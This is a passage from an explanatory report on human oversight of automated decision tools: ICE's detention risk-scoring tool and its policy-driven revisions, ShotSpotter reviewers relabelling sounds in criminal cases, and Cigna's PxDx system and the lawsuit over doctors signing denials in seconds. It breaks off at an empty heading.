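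Corey Field, a grocer in Minnesota, was tenth in line for a liver when an organisation skipped him in 2023. He died two months later, and his wife learned he had been skipped only when the Times told her. The newspaper counted more than 1,200 people over five years who died after organisations skipped them near the top of a list. Some of their doctors might have refused the organ anyway, but because the doctors never had to decide, families could not show that a patient had lost a transplant.

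Telling patients promptly would not get the organ back. Organisations have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, and by then the organ has been transplanted into someone else. Marcus's surgeon knew enough to object the same day, but the operation in Illinois had already begun. A complaint could at most change how the organisation treats future patients.

The dashboard shows patterns that no single patient could see, but patients cannot use it to find out whether they were skipped. HRSA also prepares a compliance report on each organisation but withholds these reports from the public. It explains in a published sample that the numbers are often so small that a reader might identify a donor or recipient.

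## An immigration detention tool changed to fit policy

In US immigration detention, officials rewrote the formula several times, first to match what reviewers were already deciding and later to carry out presidents' policies. Transplant staff, by contrast, skip patients without changing the formula that ranks them.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people while the government decides whether to deport them. The law requires ICE to detain some of them, such as people with certain criminal convictions. It can detain the others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without one. Federal rules require ICE to make that choice case by case, based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee (Koulish and Evans, 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*).

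Since January 2013, officers across the country have used a computer program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide whom to detain. Its scoring rules stayed secret until Evans and Koulish (2020) published them in *Manipulating Risk*, after years of records requests and a lawsuit. They also asked for the evidence behind the points, but the department produced none.

### From an interview to a recommendation

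An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and the program checks whether the law requires detention. The program then calculates a public safety score, mostly from criminal records, and a flight risk score, mostly from the officer's interview with the detainee.

In the first version, a conviction within the past five years added between 2 and 7 points to the public safety score, depending on how serious the offence was. Suspected gang membership added 7. An arrest for drunk driving or domestic violence made someone at least a medium risk, even without a conviction. Scores of 0 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 11 as medium and 12 or more as high.

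In the flight score, warning signs added points and community ties subtracted them. For example, having no stable address added 2. Someone who lived with close family (−1), had a child with US citizenship (−2), had spent six months at the same address (−1) and held valid government identification (−1) scored −5, just low enough to count as low risk. Without the identification, the score was −4, which counted as medium risk. Scores of 2 or more counted as high risk.

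The program combined the two risk levels into a recommendation. The officer recorded whether they agreed with it, and a supervisor made the final decision. Both had to explain any disagreement with the recommendation. The supervisor saw the risk levels but did not have to look at the facts behind them. In some cases the program made no recommendation and left the decision to the supervisor.

| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
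|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, offer bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
| Medium | High | Detain, offer bond | Detain, offer bond | Detain |
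| High | Low | Detain, offer bond | Detain, offer bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Detain, offer bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Detain, offer bond | Detain | Detain |

These recommendations applied to people ICE was free to release. ICE also moved the boundaries between low, medium and high in 2014 and 2015, so the same label does not always describe the same kind of people.

### Overrides in the first year

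In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of recommendations, according to Evans and Koulish. The program recommended detention without bond in 47% of cases, but supervisors ordered it in 76%. The program recommended release in 0.8% of cases, while supervisors ordered it in 10%, probably including many of the one-fifth of cases that the program had left for them to decide.

The most common reason for an override was a fault in the program. The law required detention for people in expedited removal, a fast form of deportation without a hearing, but the program recommended bond for them. Supervisors corrected this case by case, which alerted the designers to the mistake, until ICE changed the rule later in 2013.

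The next most common reason was drunk driving. In about 30% of these cases, supervisors refused bond although the program had recommended it. Some field offices automatically detained everyone with a drunk-driving offence, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Overrides were therefore inconsistent, and two people with the same record could get different decisions depending on which office held them. The department had built the tool partly to reduce such differences, but ICE told its staff from the start that the tool "does not replace local bond guidance and discretion".

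### New scores to match the supervisors

In January 2014, ICE changed the scoring. It told field offices in a memo that the new version would better match the decisions staff were making, and predicted "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

One change raised the points for a conviction in the past five years for possessing a drug other than marijuana from 2 to 4, while the highest score that counted as low risk fell from 4 to 3. Someone with one such conviction therefore moved from low to medium risk and could no longer get a recommendation for release. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the change on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, not on evidence that people with low scores had committed new crimes after release.

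Other changes made release more likely. Petty theft and illegal re-entry earned fewer points, and family ties counted for more. The tool now recommended release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. ICE was therefore bringing the tool's recommendations closer to its own supervisors' decisions, which were stricter than the tool's for people with criminal records and more lenient for some without them.

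### What a falling override rate can hide

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) tracked how often officers disagreed with the tool across 1.4 million assessments and 19 versions of its scoring, from 2012 to 2016. The disagreement rate fell from about 30% to just over 15% in the year after the November 2012 election. It later dropped to about 4%, then rose to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

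The 2014 scoring changes cannot explain the first part of that fall, which came before them. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have been getting used to the tool. The correction for expedited removal may also have contributed.

The 2014 changes could lower the override rate without changing any decisions. Suppose 100 people each have one recent drug conviction. The tool recommends releasing all of them, and supervisors override it to detain 60. If ICE then reclassifies these people as medium risk, the tool makes no recommendation and supervisors decide. They detain the same 60 people, but none of those detentions counts as an override. If ICE instead has the tool recommend detention, the same decisions produce 40 overrides, and supervisors have to justify the 40 releases rather than the 60 detentions.

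Suppose also that only 5 of the 100 people would have fled or committed a crime if released. Then at least 55 of the 60 detentions were unnecessary under all three versions, but the override rate does not show this.

A low override rate can therefore mean that reviewers carefully checked a good tool, that they rubber-stamped its recommendations, or that designers built the reviewers' habits into it. In the last case, any bias the reviewers had becomes part of the tool's rules, and officers who never shared it receive recommendations that reflect it. Koulish and Evans report that ICE judged the tool's effectiveness by how often officers overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make this kind of change. The same problem can arise when developers train AI agents on people's approvals, as discussed later.

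Overrides are still worth studying, as the expedited removal cases show. But before changing the scores, designers need to know whether the overrides were right. For drug possession, they would have to check how often people with such convictions fled or reoffended after release. As with bail, this check would not cover people who stayed in detention.

### How far the reviewers leaned towards detention

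To measure which way officers leaned, Koulish and Calvo compared how often officers disagreed with the tool's ratings of low and high risk to public safety.

| Version of the tool | Disagreement, low-risk rating | Disagreement, high-risk rating | Gap in points | Part of gap left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (from late 2012) | 32.6% | 17.8% | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| 6.3 (2015–2016) | 20.3% | 1.7% | 18.6 | 9.9 |

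By 2016, officers had almost stopped disagreeing with high-risk ratings but still disagreed with a fifth of the low-risk ones.

Some of the gap could arise because the two groups of cases differ in other ways, such as flight risk or how busy the office was. Koulish and Calvo therefore used a standard method from labour economics, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap into two parts:

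gap = difference in the cases + difference in how officers respond to similar cases

The second part, which they call "punitive bias", accounted for about a third of the gap in the earlier version and just over half in the later one.

The calculation can't fully support that name. The second part also includes anything missing from the data, such as a detail in the file that gave an officer good reason to doubt a low rating. Disagreeing with a low-risk rating also didn't always mean favoring detention, since the early version recommended detention for some people with a low public safety risk. Still, the February 2013 figures also show that supervisors chose detention without bond far more often than the tool recommended it.

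Koulish and Calvo also found signs of political influence. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers disagreed with about 26% of low-risk ratings in the surrounding weeks, but with 43.5% the day after the announcement and 53.1% the day after that. The size of this jump is uncertain because the paper's statistical model puts the disagreement rate for low-risk ratings in the same weeks at only 7.4%, and Koulish and Calvo don't explain the difference. The gap in disagreement between low- and high-risk ratings was also wider near elections, which resembles the pattern among the bail judges, though the tool's newness may also explain the wider gap in 2012.

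### Date of arrival as flight risk

In November 2014, President Obama announced new enforcement priorities, which included people who had recently entered the country. ICE rewrote the flight score to match in February 2015. Entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and a score of 9 or more counted as high risk. Family, a settled home and other ties could remove at most 6 points, so none of these recent entrants could score as low risk. ICE also removed the points deducted for having a lawyer and those added for having previously absconded.

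The earlier version already measured people's ties to the country directly, though recent arrival may also be a rough sign of weak ties. Evans and Koulish found no data about who had fled that would support the new points. Other changes in the same revision were more lenient. For example, most traffic offences stopped counting towards public safety risk.

The tool also stopped recommending bond. NYCLU (2020), a court declaration on the New York Civil Liberties Union's website, dates this to about February 2015. Supervisors could still set a bond, but in the New York area they almost never did. Koulish and Evans found that ICE offered bond to 21% of the people it detained there in 2013, 2% in 2015 and one of 1,525 in 2016. The others had to ask an immigration judge for bond, which could take weeks.

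### The end of the release recommendation

In January 2017, President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting people live in the community while their cases proceed. New York's supervisors responded before the software was changed. Their override rate for people with a low public safety risk rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May.

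On 5 June, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release. The override rate in New York quickly dropped, but detention did not. Before February 2015, ICE had released between 50% and 70% of the people there whom the tool rated low risk on both scores. After June 2017, it released fewer than 5%.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) estimated the effect of the June change with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before a date with those just after it. People whom ICE processed in early June should have been much like those it processed in late May, so a sudden jump in outcomes probably came from the new software. Gradual trends, including officers' growing strictness since January, should not produce one.

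Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers departed from detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. A release that the tool might once have recommended now required an officer to reject its recommendation and a supervisor to let that decision stand.

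Hausman's figures also give clearer evidence that officers leaned towards detention. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Judges in Kentucky also rejected most recommendations for release, but Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers almost never overrode a risk tool in favour of release. He suggests the reason may be that ICE officers lack independence, since, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

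The study cannot isolate the effect of removing the release recommendation, because ICE changed the flight scores at the same time and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. An instruction to staff on the same day could also have contributed. Supervisors may have overruled more releases because they trusted the tool, or because they understood what the agency's leaders wanted.

### The government's explanation

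The department said in a statement that it had removed the recommendation "to better align" ICE's processes with the executive order, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). An ICE spokesman said in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* that the tool could still make recommendations about bond or pass a case to an officer, and that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers".

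The claim about bond conflicts with the records showing that bond recommendations ended in 2015. The claim about final decisions is correct but reveals little about how much checking the officers did. It also illustrates lent authority, because the officer's formal power to decide made it easier to defend a tool that never recommended release.

### Policy direction and individual assessment

As in Kentucky, a recommendation depends on an estimate, *r*, of the risk that a person will flee or do harm, and on a limit, *t*, to the risk the government will accept. ICE should release the person when

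*r* < *t*

Evidence should determine *r*, but *t* is a political choice. A president who wins an election on a promise of stricter enforcement has a fair claim to lower *t*, and ICE officers have more reason than judges to follow the president's policy, because they work for the executive branch. Officers can also frustrate elected leaders by overriding the tool. The Obama administration introduced it partly to steer officers towards less detention, and many early overrides worked against that policy.

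The 2015 change is harder to defend on these grounds because it altered the risk estimate, *r*. An administration can decide to concentrate on recent arrivals, but that decision does not make any of them more likely to flee. After the change, a "high flight risk" rating might have reflected an enforcement priority instead of a likelihood of fleeing. ICE could have told supervisors openly that recent arrivals were a priority without changing the risk estimate.

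The 2017 change mainly lowered the limit, *t*, so far that no score, however good, could earn a recommendation for release. The government can reply that the tool still referred some cases to supervisors and that officers could still release anyone the law allowed. But federal rules require a decision based on each person's danger and flight risk, and a policy that makes those facts irrelevant conflicts with that requirement. Direction from above becomes outside pressure when, as here, it pushes reviewers away from the merits they are supposed to judge. Evans and Koulish go further and argue that the resulting detentions violate the Constitution.

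Kentucky's law was also public, so voters and lawyers could argue about it. ICE did not show its risk assessments to detainees, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed their detention. The public learned of the June 2017 change about a year later, from the press. NYCLU sued ICE for records in December 2018 after months with almost no response, and the New York figures come from the data it obtained. A policy inside a scoring rule can therefore go without the oversight that a published regulation would receive.

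### Use of the tool since 2021

Later checks on the tool have focused on releases. HSToday, a homeland security trade publication, describes a June 2024 audit by the department's inspector general. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released about 3% of them. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 71% of them. They blamed ICE's lack of oversight of how staff used the tool.

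Missing explanations are a failure of review because nobody can tell whether a release was based on good information. But when a tool almost always recommends detention, nearly every release is an override and few detentions are. If auditors examine only overrides, they will ask officers to explain releases but seldom ask why they detained someone who posed little risk.

The inspector general recommended that ICE put one office in charge of the process and adopt a written policy on when to use the tool and how to justify departing from its recommendations. The policy recommendation is now closed, but the one for a responsible office remains open. Little public information is available about how officers have used the tool in 2025 and 2026, including whether it can again recommend release.

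## Gunshot alerts reclassified by human reviewers

ICE's officers were under pressure from government policy. The people who review gunshot alerts work for a private company, and its customers, mainly police departments, can put pressure on them.

The company, now called SoundThinking, sells ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire in more than 140 American cities. Police use its alerts to send officers to a scene, and prosecutors use its recordings and reports in court.

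### From a loud noise to an alert

*SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) describes how the system detects and locates possible gunshots. Microphones on light poles and similar structures, usually 15 to 20 per square mile, pick up sounds that start suddenly and fade fast. A program then estimates where each sound came from by comparing when it reached different microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang a second before another, the source was about 340 metres closer to the first. Buildings make this harder by blocking and reflecting sound.

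The program also classifies the sound, which is difficult because fireworks, nail guns and backfiring cars can sound like gunfire. Finally, a reviewer in Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The company aims to complete the process in under a minute.

Until 2011, police and emergency dispatchers checked the sounds themselves. The company then hired its own reviewers to deal with false alarms. Paul Greene, one of its engineers, blamed the false alarms on the program's lack of "an ear to listen".

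### What reviewers may override

Little was known about how the reviewers decide until a Chicago court released a confidential 19-page operations document, which the Associated Press described in *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*. The document's author, a former police officer who supervised a review centre, tells reviewers to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire and whether its visual trace looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". If the recording is convincing enough, it may "override all other characteristics".

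The document says New York's police asked for every sound to be classified as either gunfire or not gunfire, with no alerts for "probable gunfire". A reviewer who is unsure therefore has to choose one within seconds. Experts told the Associated Press that this could lead reviewers to report gunfire on weak evidence. But the document also lists "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind" as a factor, which should make reviewers more cautious.

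In 2021 the company said that its reviewers agreed with the program more than 90% of the time. It has since declined to say whether this is still true. Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewers' reversals are right, which the agreement rate does not show. The rate also combines gunshot alerts that reviewers dismissed with other noises that they reclassified as gunshots.

The company says its alerts are 97% accurate, a figure checked by an analytics firm it hired. Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, found that 89% of alerts in Chicago over 21 months led police to no evidence of a gun crime. The company replies that someone may fire a gun without leaving anything for police to record. That is true, but it also means readers often cannot tell from police reports whether a reviewer was right.

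Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that the company should test whether the program and reviewer together do better than the program alone. In a study he worked on, a voice-recognition system identified voices better than all the human listeners did. He said he did not know whether the same would be true of gunshots.

### The murder charge against Michael Williams

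On the night of 31 May 2020, during unrest over the police killing of George Floyd, Michael Williams, 65, gave a neighbour, Safarian Herring, a lift in Chicago. Williams told police that a man in another car fired at them and hit Herring in the head. Williams drove him to hospital, where Herring died two days later.

ShotSpotter's microphones picked up a loud noise that night. Burke, Mendoza and colleagues report in *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* that the program classified it as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and that a reviewer relabeled it a gunshot. According to the company, the reviewer did so within a minute of the detection. Police did not arrest Williams until almost three months later, so the reviewer could not have been trying to help a case against him.

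The reviewer may well have been right. Even if the program's confidence scores are reliable, two in every hundred labels with a score of 98% will be wrong. The system also placed the noise near the intersection where Williams said the shooting happened. But people were setting off fireworks in the city that weekend, so the match does not prove that the microphones recorded the fatal shot.

Prosecutors argued that Williams had shot Herring inside the car. They had silent video of the car driving through an intersection, and they said another car in the video appeared to have its windows up. Police had no eyewitness and no known motive, and they found no gun at the scene.

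A gunshot at that intersection fits both Williams's account and the prosecutors' theory, so the reviewer's label could not show who fired. The label may even have favoured Williams, because the company's contract with Chicago warned that the system could not usually be relied on for shots inside vehicles. If the microphones did record the fatal shot, that makes a shot from outside the car more likely.

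Williams spent 11 months in jail. His lawyers asked the judge to examine whether ShotSpotter's method was scientifically valid, and prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence instead of defending it. In July 2021 the judge dismissed the case at the prosecutors' request for insufficient evidence.

SoundThinking (2026) takes credit for Williams's release. The company says that when it learned of the prosecutors' theory, it contacted them on its own initiative to tell them that the system is not designed to detect shots inside a closed vehicle. It also points out that the arrest report never mentioned ShotSpotter. But in 2021 it would not say when it had contacted prosecutors. Williams's lawyer, Brendan Max, who also wrote the article on ShotSpotter's method, said that prosecutors never told him about the limitation and that they dropped the charges two months after he subpoenaed their correspondence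 with the company.

In March 2026, WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reported that Chicago would pay Williams $500,000 to end his lawsuit. One of his lawyers said police had framed him. The city did not accept liability, the court made no finding on the claim, and Williams had not sued the company.

### The dispute over the location

Much of the early coverage accused the company of changing the alert's location as well as its label, which would have been worse. The first alert gave an address on South Lake Shore Drive, about a mile from the intersection, and a later report for the court gave one on the street where Williams had been driving. Vice's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (2021) originally reported that the company had also changed the coordinates.

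Both reports contained maps and coordinates for the same intersection. According to the company, the program attached the wrong street address to the right place because the point lay inside a large park whose official address is about a mile away.

ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply in Further Opposition* (2022), a filing in the company's defamation suit against Vice, lists the outlets that had corrected their stories. The Associated Press added a clarification, the Daily Mail removed the words "fabricated AI evidence" from a headline, and the technology site Hot Hardware retracted its article. Vice at first refused to make a correction but later added an editor's note confirming that the coordinates had stayed the same. A Delaware judge had dismissed the suit in June 2022. Security Sales & Integration's *Vice Media Walks Back Claims of ShotSpotter Altering Evidence* quotes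 his reason, that "sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness". He was ruling on libel law and did not find that Vice's report was accurate.

### A fifth shot in Rochester

In Rochester, New York, the company revised its classification after police contacted it. On 1 April 2016, Officer Joseph Ferrigno chased Silvon Simmons, a passenger in a car that resembled a suspect's. Ferrigno fired four times and hit Simmons three times. He said Simmons had shot first, while Simmons said he had no gun.

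The program had labelled the sounds as a helicopter and sent no alert. Later that night, police officer Mark Wiater asked the company to check a longer stretch of the recording "for additional shots". The record then changed as follows, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023).

| Stage | Label | Shots counted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
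| First detection, 1 April | Helicopter | 3 | The program |
| Shortly before 1 a.m., 2 April | Multiple gunshots | 4 | An employee, who noted "per customer" |
| Forensic report, 8 April | Gunshots | 5 | Greene, using the longer recording |

The fifth sound came about two seconds before the other four. Ferrigno had fired only four times, so a fifth gunshot would have to be someone else's, which would support his account.

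Simmons accused the company of conspiring with police to fabricate that shot. The judge found no evidence of this and dismissed his claims against the company. Wiater never said how many shots he expected, even when the employee asked, and the employee did not know who was supposed to have fired. But when a prosecutor asked Greene why an employee had made the change from helicopter to gunshots, Greene had testified that the police had told them to, and that this "happens all the time".

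A jury had acquitted Simmons of trying to kill Ferrigno but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. In 2018 the trial judge concluded that he should have excluded the recording and Greene's testimony that the sounds were gunshots, so he threw out the conviction. Prosecutors said they could not prove the charge without this evidence, and the judge dismissed the case.

Simmons's lawsuit against the officers and the city went to trial in 2024, and he lost. This time the judge let jurors hear the recording, but barred the company's staff from giving an opinion on whether the sounds were gunshots. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that approach in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025). It held that the recording was relevant and authentic enough for jurors to hear, and that its reliability was for them to judge. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, the company's response, Clark and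 Dooher say the ruling confirms that its technology meets "the highest standards of accuracy", but the court did not decide that question.

### How a customer can influence the answer

The two cases involve different kinds of review. The reviewer in Chicago had no suspect in mind and less than a minute to decide. In that situation, customers' interests could favour either decision, because police want to hear about real shootings but dislike wasted trips. Some cities have ended their contracts over false alarms and missed gunfire. New York's request for definite labels is a clearer example of customer influence, but it affected how reviewers handled every doubtful sound and did not favour one side in any particular case.

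When police ask for a second look after a shooting, they often already have a theory. A search for additional shots can raise the count but is unlikely to lower it. In a 2018 Chicago case, an alert first reported two shots, both fired by an officer. Police asked the company to look for more, and Greene found five, which prosecutors used against a man accused of shooting a federal agent. All five may have been real. Shell casings turned up near the doorway where the man had stood, though nobody could match them to the bullets that hit the agent.

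An analyst who wants to help a customer may give in to this kind of outside pressure without lying, by resolving an honest doubt in the customer's favour. An analyst who knows the police's theory can also lead a jury to count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. If the analyst calls a faint bang a gunshot partly because an officer reported being shot at, the jury may treat the analysis as independent support for the officer's account.

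### A reviewer's opinion in the machine's name

Courts can overlook the human reviewer. At Angelo Weeden's trial, a detective testified that the ShotSpotter system had detected two shots, according to the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden* (2021). Weeden objected that he could not cross-examine whoever had made the report. According to the legal blog post *Confrontation Clause; Testimonial Statements*, the court answered that there was nobody to cross-examine because the report was automatically generated.

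*Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden* (Todd, 2023), the state supreme court's majority opinion, likewise describes the report as a summary "created by a computerized system". The court ruled that the report did not count as testimony. But Public Source, a Pittsburgh news outlet, reported that human reviewers help decide whether a sound is likely to be gunfire. If a reviewer confirmed or changed the label in Weeden's case, the jury heard that person's opinion presented as a machine's measurement.

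This is lent authority in reverse, because a person's judgement carries more weight when it is presented as the machine's. The defence may also lose the chance to question that person. The stakes have since grown in Pennsylvania. In May 2026, *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (Hall, 2026) reported a ruling that ShotSpotter's "automated alerts", together with other factors, can justify an arrest.

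### Records and independence a court would need

A court first needs a complete history of the classification. This should show the program's original label and confidence score, each later change with its time, author and reason, any messages from police, and what the analyst knew about the case. Parts of this history already exist. The company's own report on the Rochester shooting contained the words "helicopter" and "per customer", which Simmons's lawyers could ask about.

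The defence also needs the original recording so that its own expert can listen to it. In Rochester, the company's original recording no longer existed, and jurors heard an edited copy. This does not show that anyone tampered with the recording, but it made the question harder to settle.

Even a full history can't show how often reviewers are wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to fire guns at known places and times, mix the recordings with fireworks and other noises, and give them to reviewers who don't know the answers. Comparing the reviewers' answers with the program's labels would show what review adds, and giving the same recordings to several reviewers would show whether the answer depends on who is on duty. The tests should also include recordings with no extra shot, to find out how often reviewers report one anyway when asked to look for "additional shots".

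Max, who has an obvious interest as a defence lawyer, says the company has never done adequate testing of this kind and refuses to disclose who its reviewers are or how they qualified. He cites evidence that they get two to six weeks of training on the job, compared with a year or two for fingerprint examiners. The company says its own data from millions of incidents prove the value of human review. Max recommends checking the software under an engineering standard that would require the testers, their managers and their funding to be independent of the developer.

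Second reviews need similar independence. An analyst outside the company could listen to the whole recording and write down a shot count before learning anything about the case or what police hope to find. If that analyst also heard five shots in the Rochester recording, the count would be much stronger evidence of a fifth shot than one made at a customer's request.

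## Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials selected by an algorithm

At Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, company doctors refused payment for tests and treatments without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published their account in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Its reporters worked with The Capitol Forum and also used internal company documents.

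### How a mismatch becomes a denial

After treating or testing a patient, a clinic or laboratory sends the insurer a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. The insurer can refuse to pay if it considers the care not "medically necessary", but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Usually a nurse screens the claim, then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question.

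Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", made small claims cheap to deny. A team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, listed the diagnoses for which each procedure was acceptable. The software can automatically approve claims that match the list. The rest go to a medical director as proposed denials, and the director can sign many of them at once.

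Cigna had been paying for a test for nerve damage without review. In 2014 it considered adding the test to the list, and then did so. Staff expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If an ordinary review costs $200, reviewing those claims one by one would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. The denials made financial sense only if each took very little of a doctor's time.

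California law lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, refuse care as medically unnecessary. State regulations also require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim. Patients who sued Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that its policies promised decisions "by a Medical Director". A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but the company's lawyers approved it.

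### What a doctor can do in 1.2 seconds

According to documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full-time for those two months. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the same period, which would take about a week of full-time work at the average speed and about five years at five minutes each.

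Review time can reveal rubber-stamping that an agreement rate would not, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. At that average, even if the doctors had spent five minutes on some files and no time on the rest, they could have read only 1,200 of the 300,000 files, or 0.4%. A longer review time doesn't prove that a doctor considered the file, since a doctor can leave it open for five minutes without thinking about it.

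A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said it took ten seconds to do 50 denials. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The scorecard was a form of outside pressure because it gave them a reason to sign faster that was unrelated to the patients.

The doctors' speed does not show how many of the denials were wrong. The 300,000 cases are all denials, so they also don't show how often a doctor declined to sign or how many claims the software approved. Without those numbers, nobody outside Cigna can calculate *c* or *w*, the shares of wrong and right outputs that the doctors reversed.

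### Cigna's account of the system

Cigna told ProPublica that the news outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say Cigna's doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that PxDx never stops anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment. The patient may still get the bill, although Cigna says most of its contracts with in-network providers forbid charging patients the unpaid balance.

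In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admits using the system to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

Cigna describes the doctors' role more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed with the plaintiffs. It says medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approve a denial if they agree the care was unnecessary. Cigna says they can work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflect the medical evidence. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not offer another.

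PxDx may well speed up payment for some claims while producing mass denials of others. But it could not have sped up payment much for the nerve test, which Cigna was already covering without review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same objection about the system as a whole.

Cigna's main defence is that PxDx only picks out claims the company had a right to deny. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) points out that ProPublica's article describes the system this way. But that passage reports the view of Muney, who designed PxDx, so it is not independent evidence that the denials were correct.

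### The ruling of March 2025

Patients filed the suit in July 2023 as a proposed class action, a case on behalf of everyone in the same position. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a breach of the law. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed.

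Cigna had argued that it kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because medical directors used PxDx. Drozd applied the standard most favourable to Cigna, which gives an insurer discretion to interpret the plan, but still held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He rejected the same argument under California law, adding that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege, could not even oversee the algorithm.

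Cigna also argued that federal law on employers' benefit plans overrides the state claim. Drozd disagreed, partly because California's rule changes what insurers may sell. Customers there can no longer accept medical decisions by software in return for a lower premium. Muney may be right that individual review would require hiring many more doctors and make medicine more expensive, but California's legislature has already decided that insurers must bear that cost.

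Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving part of the case concerns how Cigna made its decisions. On that theory, Cigna could have broken its promise even where a careful doctor would also have refused to pay.

The judge also dismissed complaints about PxDx from three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. He did so because a Cigna medical officer swore that their claims had not been denied through PxDx, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this.

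| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Cigna uses PxDx to help determine medical necessity | Cigna admits it |
| Three plaintiffs' claims did not go through PxDx | The judge found this on undisputed evidence |
| A medical director who only pushes a button does not satisfy the plan | The judge ruled this as a matter of interpretation |
| Doctors spent 1.2 seconds per denial on average | ProPublica reported it from company documents, the plaintiffs allege it and Cigna disputes it |
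| Doctors left the decision to the software | The plaintiffs allege it, and the judge assumed it for the ruling |
| Cigna refused payments that it owed | The plaintiffs alleged it, but the judge dismissed this claim |

The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed on 12 August, removed Abbas from the case by agreement between the two sides. Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remain as plaintiffs, and only Dababneh still has a claim under California law. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask for permission to represent a class by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027, so no ruling on the class would come before 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

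### How a signature protects a denial

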